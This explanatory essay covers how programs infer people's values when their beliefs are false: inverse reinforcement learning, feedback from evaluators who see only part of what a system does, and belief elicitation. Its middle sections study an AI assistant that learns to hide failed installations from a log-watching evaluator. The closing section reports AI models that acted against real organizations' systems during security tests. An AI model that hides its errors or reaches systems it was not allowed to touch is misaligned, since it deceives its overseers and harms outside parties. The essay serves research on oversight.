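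Small errors of belief can have large effects when the stakes are high. Suppose a traveller thinks a flight has one chance in 10,000 of crashing, when the true chance is practically zero, and counts a fatal crash as a loss of a million units. The traveller will avoid flying as if each flight meant losing 100 units. A program that assumes the traveller knows the true risk will infer that they dislike flying itself by that amount. It may then book a two-day train journey for someone who would happily fly if they knew how safe it was.

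Including a bias in the model doesn't help if it is the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a program that explains the late nights by a preference for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys them. It might then delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

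With a correct model of the person, however, an observer can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with one reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. An observer who knows that the person is an optimist learns which reward that is, but an observer who assumes that the person knows the danger may conclude that they don't mind falling in.

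### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Researchers often lack known goals and accurate models of bias, so they have kept trying to estimate beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) framed the problem as having three unknowns: the agent's reward function, how the agent thinks the environment works, and how the environment really works. But as Reddy and colleagues point out, the experiments in that paper required the agent's beliefs to match reality. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates rewards and beliefs together in more general environments. It describes the task as difficult because the program has to invert the person's planning. The program must work out how someone would plan with each of the many combinations of beliefs and rewards it tests.

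*More Than Irrational* (2025) continues work on the problem by modelling agents with biased beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a more precise account of what choices can reveal when people decide how much attention to pay before they choose. In its simplest case, where people who look alike to the observer don't differ in hidden ways, the observer can identify one part of their utility from their choices without knowing what they believed beforehand, even if those beliefs were false.

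The rest of their utility is harder to identify. An observer who doesn't know people's initial beliefs can recover only certain features of it. Knowing all of their utility would let the observer work out those beliefs, including false ones, but an observer who starts with neither may not be able to recover both in full.

A robot can also try to correct the mistake while it is learning. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task without guidance and may overlook features that matter to them. The robot then draws their attention to features that the demonstrations left unclear and collects more demonstrations. It assumes that the prompt changes how much attention people pay to each feature, but not what they want. If someone carries a cup over a laptop at first but goes around it after the robot mentions the laptop, the robot can conclude that they cared about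 the laptop all along and had forgotten it.

Like telling employers how productive their workers are, the prompt is meant to change what people notice without changing what they want. It may not always work that way, because someone who doesn't mind carrying a cup over a laptop may still go around the laptop if they take the robot's question as a hint that they should.

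## Learning rewards from people who judge what they cannot fully see

Someone who cannot demonstrate a task can often judge which of two attempts at it is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an evaluator compares two pieces of an AI system's behaviour and picks one. A program fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the developers then train the system to earn as much of that reward as possible. Companies have used this method and its variants to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The program has to infer the evaluator's values from their choices alone.

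Those choices depend on the evaluator's beliefs for two reasons. First, the evaluator may not see everything the system did. People who rate ChatGPT's answers, for example, don't see the web pages it read. Second, the behaviour may stop before its consequences arrive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car. One ends just before the car hits a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. Most people would prefer the second clip, even though nothing bad happens in the first, because they can guess that the first car is about to crash.

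### How a program interprets a comparison

The usual model applies the noise formula from earlier sections to two options. Let G(s) be the return of a course of events s, meaning the total reward it earns. The evaluator prefers s to s′ with probability

P(s preferred to s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(s) − G(s′)]/λ))

where λ is again the amount of noise. A program can therefore convert the frequency of each answer into a difference in return. With enough comparisons, it learns every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

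This works only if the evaluator knows what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add two functions to the model for evaluators who don't. The observation function O gives what the evaluator sees, O(s), when s happens. The belief function B(s | o) gives the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o. The evaluator then compares expected returns under these beliefs:

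G̅(o) = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

The usual model assumes that the evaluator saw everything. A program that uses this model therefore gives each course of events the value it appears to have, G̅(O(s)), so the developers end up training the system to look good.

### An assistant that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. If it tries, it can leave error messages visible in the log or suppress them. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

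Suppose the evaluator dislikes failed installations, and dislikes hidden failures slightly more. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The table gives the returns for one of the cases Lang and colleagues tested.

| What happens | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return as it looks to the evaluator |
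|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| An open attempt fails | Error | −4 | −4 |
| A hidden attempt fails | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If an attempt succeeds half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth only 3, but the evaluator values it at 4.5 because they give the assistant the benefit of the doubt whenever it fails. The assistant therefore learns to suppress errors.

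A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths, they would rate an empty log below an admitted failure, and the assistant would learn to make the attempt openly.

But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose an attempt succeeds only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates that stopping is worth −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt at −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

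Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both using E⁺, the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's return, and E⁻, the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ than the best policy and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the best policy and is actually worse. Overjustification can involve giving the evaluator accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

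They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when training goes wrong because of what the evaluator can't see. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It follows from the identity

apparent return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training produces a policy with a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger than the best policy's, so either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

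Neither definition requires the assistant to intend to deceive anyone. The result depends on the evaluator having false beliefs about the policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would judge its average return correctly. In the first example, someone who knew that the assistant always suppressed errors would read every empty log as a failure and judge suppressing errors to be worth 3.

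The evaluators in this study were simulated, but human evaluators have made the same kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models led people with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers and programs.

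### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough

If the program modelled the evaluator's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it could treat the approval as approval of grasping. This is the same remedy as modelling Beth's false belief about the noodle shop. Lang and colleagues work out the limits of this remedy when the program has the exact belief function and unlimited comparisons.

Some ambiguity can remain. Take any change G′ to the returns that some reward function could produce and that satisfies

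Σ B(s | o)·G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

Adding G′ to the true returns leaves every expected return the same, so the evaluator would give the same answers. The program can therefore recover the returns, up to a constant, only if zero is the only such change.

Such a change exists in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both equally likely. A program can then learn from the answers only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Both are in fact worth 11, but the answers also fit values of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success without. A program that settled on those values would calculate that an attempt was worth 8 on average with errors suppressed and −1.5 with errors visible. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this case, a program that knew the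 evaluator's beliefs still produced an assistant that hid its errors.

In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then install the NumPy package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped. This time the program can work out the returns, because other logs show what stopping is worth. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a silent log means success, and rates such a log 4.5 units above the value of stopping. A successful installation must then be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 units more than stopping.

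Lang and colleagues tried four cases in which the usual method failed to find the best policy. A program that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck because the answers still left some ambiguity.

The program also doesn't have to know the beliefs perfectly. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the returns. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results for demonstrations, but the constant of proportionality can be large. In the NumPy example, a program that assumed 80 per cent instead of 90 would value the installation at 5.6 units, which is close. If the evaluator thought success had a 2 per cent chance and the program assumed 1 per cent, the program would value the installation at 10.

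### Beliefs about features

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. Let fᵢ be how strongly feature i is really present, bᵢ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator likes it. Then

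true return = Σ fᵢ·Rᵢ

evaluator's rating = Σ bᵢ·Rᵢ

Both use the same Rᵢ, so a program that knows the believed features can infer the Rᵢ from the ratings and apply them to the true features. Lang and Forré's main analysis assumes, for simplicity, that evaluators give numerical ratings, and an appendix covers comparisons.

In their example, code has four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity, and whether it does its job. The evaluator rates four pieces of code, believing that none has a security flaw, though one does. From the ratings, the learning program can infer how much the evaluator cares about the other three features. It can't infer how much they care about security flaws, because they believed there were none. A reward function that counted such flaws as an advantage would fit the ratings perfectly.

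A program can correct the rating of code whose flaw the evaluator missed if the evaluator notices the same flaw in another piece of code. Suppose the evaluator rates working code with no other features 2, and similar code with an obvious flaw −8, so the flaw is worth −10. If the program knows that the evaluator overlooked this flaw in earlier code rated 2, it can correct that rating to −8. It can't do this if the evaluator never recognizes any flaws.

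More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the program can build the true features of anything the system might do by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists the evaluator believed in. This condition is also necessary when the program has no other information about the Rᵢ.

Lang and Forré prove that the program doesn't need the evaluator's exact features. A broader model works if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity in it. Broadening the model makes the first condition easier to meet, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. In one example, a robot hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A model that allows different rewards for mirror-image positions cannot recover the returns. A model can recover them if it includes the assumption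 that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, which is a normative assumption but an easy one to accept.

For real tasks, Lang and Forré tentatively suggest building the broad model from the internal features of large AI models. The program would still need information about what evaluators overlook. This approach also risks assuming the answer. Lang and Forré give the example of a model with a single feature called "goodness", where measuring the goodness of each course of events would already require knowing the evaluator's values. Modelling beliefs helps only when they are easier to discover than values. That seems plausible for whether someone noticed a bug, but much less so for whether they thought an essay was wise.

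### Three ways to score an unfinished path

Beliefs also matter when the evaluator can see everything that has happened so far. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The evaluator wants it to reach the treasure quickly and compares two short paths. Path A goes one step left, away from the treasure, and path B goes two steps right, towards it. An evaluator who knows the grid would choose B, but one who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right might choose A.

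For example, suppose a row has eight cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the eighth. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 20. Let V be the total reward that the evaluator expects from a given cell onwards. For an evaluator who thinks the edges don't wrap around, V is 13 in the first cell, 14 in the second and 16 in the fourth. An evaluator who thinks they do wrap around believes the treasure is one step from the first cell, so for them the three values are 19, 18 and 16.

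Researchers have proposed three scores that might determine the evaluator's choice. Partial return adds up the rewards along the path. Cumulative advantage adds up how much worse each step is than the best step available, so a path that always takes the best step scores zero. Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V for the cell where the path ends.

| Score | Path A, edges known to be solid | Path B, edges known to be solid | Path A, edges thought to wrap | Path B, edges thought to wrap |
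|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 12 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

Partial return favours path A whatever the evaluator believes, because A is shorter. The other two scores favour B if the evaluator knows the grid and A if they think it wraps around. Those two scores also predict the same choice frequencies here, because both paths start in the same cell. They differ in what a program infers from the choices.

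Suppose the program knows that the edges are solid, and assumes that the evaluator also knows this and chooses by cumulative advantage. The evaluator acts as if moving left were the best step even in the first cell, where it only pushes the robot into a wall. The program has to conclude that the evaluator likes the robot pushing against the wall, so the robot will do this for ever. Assuming partial return causes a similar mistake in chess. If an evaluator prefers sequences in which a player captures the queen because they expect this to lead to a win, the program may conclude that capturing queens is a goal in itself.

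### How a separate value function absorbs the false belief

With bootstrapped return, a program uses the evaluator's choices to estimate a reward function r, which covers what happens on the path, and a value function V, which covers what the evaluator expects afterwards. V doesn't have to be correct.

The program can tell the two functions apart by comparing paths that end in the same cell. From the second cell, the robot can reach the first in one step, or in three by going left, right and left again. The scores are −1 + V and −3 + V, with the same V in both. The evaluator prefers the shorter path by 2 units whatever they think about the edges, so the program learns that each step lowers the score by 1 unit.

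The program can then estimate V from paths that end in different cells. An evaluator who thinks the edges wrap around prefers A to B by 4 units. A is one step shorter, which accounts for 1 unit, so the evaluator must value the first cell 3 units more than the fourth. The first cell is actually worth 3 units less. The error caused by the false belief is in V, so the program can discard V and plan a route using r and its own accurate map.

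Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works for any evaluator who satisfies two axioms:

1. *Reward representation.* Some reward function represents the evaluator's preferences between infinite futures, including gambles over them. Of any two, the evaluator prefers the one with the higher expected total reward in the long run.
2. *Alignment.* The evaluator has a single view, true or false, of how the robot and its surroundings will carry on after any path. They prefer one path to another exactly when they prefer the infinite future that begins with it and continues in that way.

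The second axiom also requires that, in the future the evaluator imagines, the share of time the robot eventually spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts.

By the alignment theorem, these axioms imply that there is a pair of functions r and V for which the evaluator always prefers the path with the higher bootstrapped return. They also imply that in every such pair, r represents the evaluator's preferences between infinite futures. A program that finds any such pair therefore has a correct reward function.

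The evaluator's beliefs do affect r in one way. The proof measures rewards relative to the average reward per step in the future that the evaluator imagines, so the numbers in r are lower for more optimistic evaluators. The difference is the same for every action in every state, so it doesn't change which of two infinite futures is better. It could matter if a task ended and rewards stopped. Knox and colleagues point out that if the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, a robot that was trying to reach a goal will avoid it, because arriving would stop the rewards. The theorem applies only if the finished task counts as another state in which time goes on.

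This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Marklund and Van Roy assume that evaluators tend to choose the paths they prefer, which excludes evaluators who tend to choose against their preferences. Given that assumption, the evaluator's beliefs about the future can be almost anything.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from comparisons may need weaker assumptions than learning from demonstrations. In a comparison, the evaluator sees some of the results of the behaviour and can tell whether their goals are being met. A demonstrator's actions reflect only what the demonstrator expected to happen.

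### Simulated evaluators with different beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated evaluators. Both wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, but one wrongly thought the edges wrapped around. That evaluator valued all the corners highly because each seemed close to the goal.

The two evaluators compared short random paths and chose by bootstrapped return with the usual noise. The program recovered their shared reward function from each evaluator's answers. When no pair of paths ended in the same cell, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the goal was very simple.

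Learning was slower when the evaluator's values, V, varied more between cells, because differences in V obscured the differences in reward. Comparing only paths that ended in the same cell made learning faster, because V cancels out.

The simulations show that the calculation works with a finite amount of data. They don't test whether the model describes people, because the simulated evaluators chose exactly as the program assumed.

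### What the theorem leaves out

The long-run requirement excludes some beliefs about permanent consequences. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one path leads to a trap where the robot will lose one unit every minute forever, and another to a place where it will gain one every minute forever. The difference between the two futures is infinite, so no finite V can represent it.

The alignment axiom also requires the evaluator's expectations to depend only on where a path ends, but real evaluators learn from what they watch. Someone who had seen a robot bump into the edge a few times would probably stop expecting it to reappear on the other side, but the simulated evaluator's expectations never changed. People might also expect a robot that has moved clumsily to keep doing so, and they would then expect different futures after two paths that ended in the same cell. Marklund and Van Roy suggest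 extending the model to evaluators who revise their beliefs as they watch.

Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the evaluator sees every state on the path, which excludes the problem that Lang and colleagues study. In the CUDA example, a separate V would not stop the assistant from hiding its errors, because the evaluator is mistaken about what has already happened. The program would still rate a hidden failure at −2 and an open one at −4. Marklund and Van Roy propose combining the two approaches in future work.

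The method can fail even with full information if people choose differently. The next table shows when a program with unlimited comparisons would learn a reward function that matches the evaluator's goals, assuming the program itself knows how the environment works.

| How the evaluator really chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
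|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. But no program in the table succeeds if evaluators choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. These evaluators judge each step by whether it was a good decision, so their false beliefs affect the score of every step, and the program can't confine the effect to a term for the end of the path.

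It therefore matters whether people judge decisions or results. Someone who watches a friend buy a winning lottery ticket might think the purchase was foolish or be glad it happened. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they choose.

### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After exclusions, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

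Knox and colleagues compared partial return with regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed. Regret was better at predicting preferences that they had not used to fit the models, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average log-loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, and the partial return model about 54 per cent.

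A further test gives clearer evidence that people look ahead. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more. Marklund and Van Roy cite similar evidence from 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where reward functions fitted on the assumption of partial return included rewards that people expected later.

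The delivery data are much less informative about the choice between regret and bootstrapped return. The van always moved as directed, and in such a game a path's regret equals

V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

The part in brackets is the bootstrapped return, so as long as V is accurate, the two models make the same predictions for any pair of paths that start in the same place. Their predictions can differ when the starting points differ, because regret also depends on how good the van's prospects were at the start.

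With several hundred preferences or more, programs that assumed either partial return or regret learned near-optimal driving routes, though those that assumed regret usually did slightly better. With fewer preferences, the programs that assumed regret succeeded more often. An imperfect model of choice may therefore be good enough when evaluators understand the task and there is plenty of data.

Knox and colleagues taught every participant the rules, so the experiment could not show how people choose when their beliefs are false. They discarded the answers of people who did badly on a test of the rules, and of anyone who preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't, because they took that preference as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. They were very likely right, but the comparison alone could not rule out that a participant understood the game and wanted to hit the sheep.

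## Evidence other than choices

Knox and colleagues could have asked the people who preferred to hit a sheep how much they thought it would cost them. An answer of "nothing" would have meant that the person had misunderstood the game, and "50 dollars" that they had been careless or wanted to hit the sheep. Economists have usually avoided asking people what they believe, but Manski thinks they should ask instead of making assumptions.

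### Asking people what they expect

One of Manski's examples is the decision to go to college. Economists generally assume that young people consider how a degree would affect their earnings, but they have made very different guesses about what earnings young people expect. In 1971, Richard Freeman assumed that students expect the average income of earlier students who chose the same subject. In 1979, Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen assumed that students also allow for their own ability and know how it affects earnings.

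The choice of assumption about what people know can reverse the conclusion about what they value. Suppose college adds 10,000 dollars a year to the earnings of strong students and nothing to those of weak ones. The two groups are the same size, and everyone expects the average gain of 5,000 dollars, so strong and weak students go to college equally often. An economist who assumes that students know their own gains may conclude from this that they don't care about money. A survey would reveal the mistake, because both groups would say they expected 5,000 dollars.

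Manski doubts that students could know their true gains, because they would have to solve the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked people for probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job or becoming a victim of crime. Manski suggests letting people give a range if they have no exact probability in mind.

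A survey replaces an assumption about what people believe with an assumption that they answer honestly and carefully. People rarely have a reason to lie to a stranger about their chance of losing their job, but they may not think hard about it. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) explains that household surveys usually can't reward accurate answers because nobody can check the answers straight away. Laboratory experimenters can check answers straight away and reward the accurate ones.

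### Paying for honest answers

The most common way to pay for a stated probability is the quadratic scoring rule. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, used a version that works as follows. If Alice reports an R per cent chance of rain, she receives 200R − R² points if it rains and 10,000 − R² if it stays dry. The experimenter later exchanges the points for money. If she really thinks the probability of rain is p, she expects an average of

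200pR − R² + 10,000(1 − p)

which is highest when R = 100p. The table shows what she can expect if she thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent.

| Reported chance of rain | Points if it rains | Points if it stays dry | Average points she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 70% | 9,100 | 5,100 | 8,300 |
| 80% | 9,600 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| 90% | 9,900 | 1,900 | 8,300 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

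Honesty pays best, but only just. Misreporting by ten percentage points costs her about 1 per cent of her expected earnings.

The rule also assumes that she cares only about her average payment. Suppose she dislikes risk, and her utility rises with the square root of the money she receives, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. If she believes the chance of rain is 80 per cent, she then does best by reporting 74 per cent. This lowers her average payment slightly but leaves her better off if it stays dry. An observer who sees a report of 74 per cent can't tell whether she believes 74 per cent and doesn't mind risk, or believes 80 per cent and dislikes risk.

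A stake in the event causes a further error. Suppose Alice will also receive 10,000 points from someone else if it rains. She will then have much less if it stays dry, so she lowers her report to 68 per cent as insurance. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a bonus of this kind lowers the reported probability for anyone averse to risk. They also show that if the person can bet on the event at the same time, the report may not depend on belief at all. If the bet pays even money, a risk-averse person will always report 50 per cent across a range of beliefs. That report makes the scoring rule pay the same whether or not the event happens, and the person acts on their belief by changing the size of the bet.

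Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where they could afford a top payment slightly higher than a new graduate's average monthly salary. Participants reported probabilities for 30 events, such as two ten-sided dice adding up to between 2 and 6. The experimenters knew the true probabilities, so they could measure the errors in these reports.

Reports leaned towards one half, as the theory predicts for people who dislike risk. Reports were lower when people had a stake in the event, and the more they bet on it, the more biased their reports were. Multiplying the payments by ten made the bias worse. Without a reward for accuracy, reports were less biased but noisier. However, the bias was also larger for events whose probabilities were harder to calculate. Dislike of risk doesn't explain this, so some participants may have got the odds wrong.

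Paying Alice for her probability also fails in the case where the observer needs it most. The confident Alice puts her chance of winning at 80 per cent, but each chip matters more to her if Bob has the straight flush, so she accepts the same bets as the Alice who thinks the odds are even. A scoring rule that pays in chips is only another set of bets, so both will report 50 per cent. If the observer asks the confident Alice without paying her, and she has no reason to lie, she may say 80.

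People can also answer carefully without being paid for accuracy. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked people to estimate how much of a wheel of fortune was blue, and let them watch up to 20 spins before answering. People who received a flat fee put in as much effort as those paid by the scoring rule, and their estimates were about as good.

### Correcting for dislike of risk

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, keep the scoring rule but correct the answers. They first ask each person about events with known odds, to see what that person reports when the true probability is 80 per cent, 70 per cent and so on. They then use these results to work out the beliefs behind the person's other reports. If Alice reports 74 per cent for an event that she knows has an 80 per cent chance, a later report of 74 per cent about the weather means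 that she believes the chance is 80 per cent. The observer doesn't need to know whether she shades her reports because she dislikes risk or because she gives small probabilities extra weight. The method can also handle statements that nobody can attach odds to, such as their example that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

Sonnemans and Offerman had tried an early form of this correction on 21 people, three of whom they had to exclude because their choices were inconsistent. It made little difference to the average report, which was 60.8 per cent before correction and 60.3 after. In the 2009 experiment, the 93 participants reported exactly one half about three times as often as they should have. This is harder to correct, because if Alice gives the same answer for every belief between 45 and 55 per cent, the observer can't work backwards from it to a single belief.

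The correction makes the measurement of beliefs depend on values again. To interpret Alice's report, the observer has to measure her attitude to risk and assume that it is the same for the weather as for dice. The correction also misses some distortions. The confident Alice would report honestly on dice, because the dice have nothing to do with Bob's cards. The observer would conclude that her reports needed no correction, and would still believe that she put her chance of winning at 50 per cent.

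Another method pays people in lottery tickets for a single prize instead of in points. They can only win or not win, with no safer middle outcome to choose, so their dislike of risk shouldn't matter. Sonnemans and Offerman cite evidence that the method doesn't work well in practice. It also wouldn't help with the confident Alice if the value of the prize to her, too, depended on Bob's cards.

### Two programs for Alice

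An observer who could see how Alice reaches her decision would not have to rely on what she says. Armstrong illustrates this by writing Alice's weighing of her cards against Bob's manner as a short program. It calculates

x = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂

where h₁ comes from her cards, h₂ comes from his manner, and a is the weight on her cards. The program calls if x is above one half and folds otherwise.

Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2, because Bob looks confident. If a is 0.9, then x is 0.91 and the program calls. A second version has a = 0.1, which makes x 0.28. It also calls, because its threshold sign is reversed and it calls when x is below one half. The natural interpretation is that the first Alice trusts her cards and wants to win, while the second trusts Bob's manner and wants to lose. Anyone who can read the two programs can see this difference, even though the actions in this hand are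 the same.

These two would eventually act differently, for example when Bob looked nervous. A harder case is a program that calculates 1 − x instead of x and calls when the result is below one half. It makes the same choice as the original in every hand. It could belong to an Alice who gets her chance of winning exactly backwards and wants to lose, or to one who works out her chance of losing and wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to an observer who can look inside the program, but that observer still has to find out what the calculated number stands for.

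Armstrong's main suggestion is to watch how the number changes when Bob's cards are revealed. Suppose the number is 0.5 whenever Bob looks confident, and he then looks confident in the next ten showdowns but has the worse hand in eight of them. If the number is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, it should rise towards 0.8, and if it is an estimate of her chance of losing, it should fall towards 0.2. If it is a fixed taste for playing against confident men, it should not change.

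The test needs refining, because values can also change with experience. A number that recorded how much Alice had enjoyed calling would rise too, since she would have won eight pots. To separate the two, the observer could first show her Bob's cards after she had folded. An estimate of his cards should then change, even though she has won nothing. The observer could then let her play for double the pot without telling her anything new about the cards. A record of enjoyment should rise as she wins more, but an estimate of his cards should not. A part that changes in the first case but not the second is behaving like a belief, whatever the programmer called it.

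This still assumes that beliefs respond correctly to evidence, and some don't. Armstrong gives an example from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a card. Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin", but Alice's program has an inaccurate record of his word associations and picks "New York". Each new clue makes the record worse. An observer who applied the test strictly could relabel the record as one of what Bob does not mean, and conclude that Alice was trying to lose.

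Armstrong replies that the observer should look at what the part of Alice's mind is connected to. If it belongs to a larger model of Bob that mostly works, and that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, the part can fairly be called a bad belief about Bob. That seems right, but there is no rule for how many connections are enough. The observer is applying the principle of charity to the parts of a mind instead of to the whole person.

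The threshold sign also needs interpretation, because an Alice who wanted money but had confused the words "call" and "fold" would have the sign reversed too. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests looking for regret and surprise, which show that events did not match what a person's internal model predicted. The confused Alice would be dismayed to see her chips go to Bob, while an Alice who wanted to lose would not. An observer with internal evidence must still make assumptions about what each part does, but further experiments can test many of them.

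### Beliefs in the brain

A brain cannot be read like a program's code, so *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (Wu, Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2020) proposes inferring an animal's beliefs and rewards from its behaviour, then checking the result against neural activity. The method, called inverse rational control, assumes that the animal plans well given its own picture of the task, which may be wrong. It finds the picture and the rewards that best explain what the animal does. Researchers can then calculate what the animal should have believed at each moment. If some pattern of neural activity tracks that belief, changes from moment to moment as the belief should, and predicts the next action, the explanation has passed a test that behaviour alone could not provide.

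Wu and her co-authors designed the method for animals but tested it on simulated agents that foraged imperfectly. It recovered the agents' mistaken assumptions and their rewards. The researchers could check these results because they had chosen both the assumptions and the rewards.

With a real animal, a match would be weaker evidence. Suppose a monkey keeps opening a box that is usually empty. It may think food is fairly likely, or it may think food is unlikely but be very hungry. Either way, its belief that the box holds food should strengthen when it sees a promising cue and weaken when it finds the box empty, so the same neural activity could match both explanations. Neural activity may show when a belief changes without showing how strong it is.

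### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Researchers can inspect an AI model more fully than a brain, and can rerun it from any point with the evidence changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did both in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Four of its models had been taking security tests that required them to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they acted against real organizations' systems.

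Either the models' beliefs or their values could explain the incidents. A model may have been unwilling to harm anyone but wrongly thought its targets were simulated, or it may have cared so much about finishing the task that it would have gone ahead even if it knew they were real. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it favoured the belief explanation because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

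The most direct test replayed part of the record with the evidence changed. If a false belief explains the behaviour, correcting that belief should make the model stop behaving that way.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the target was real | 0% |
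| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a real business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

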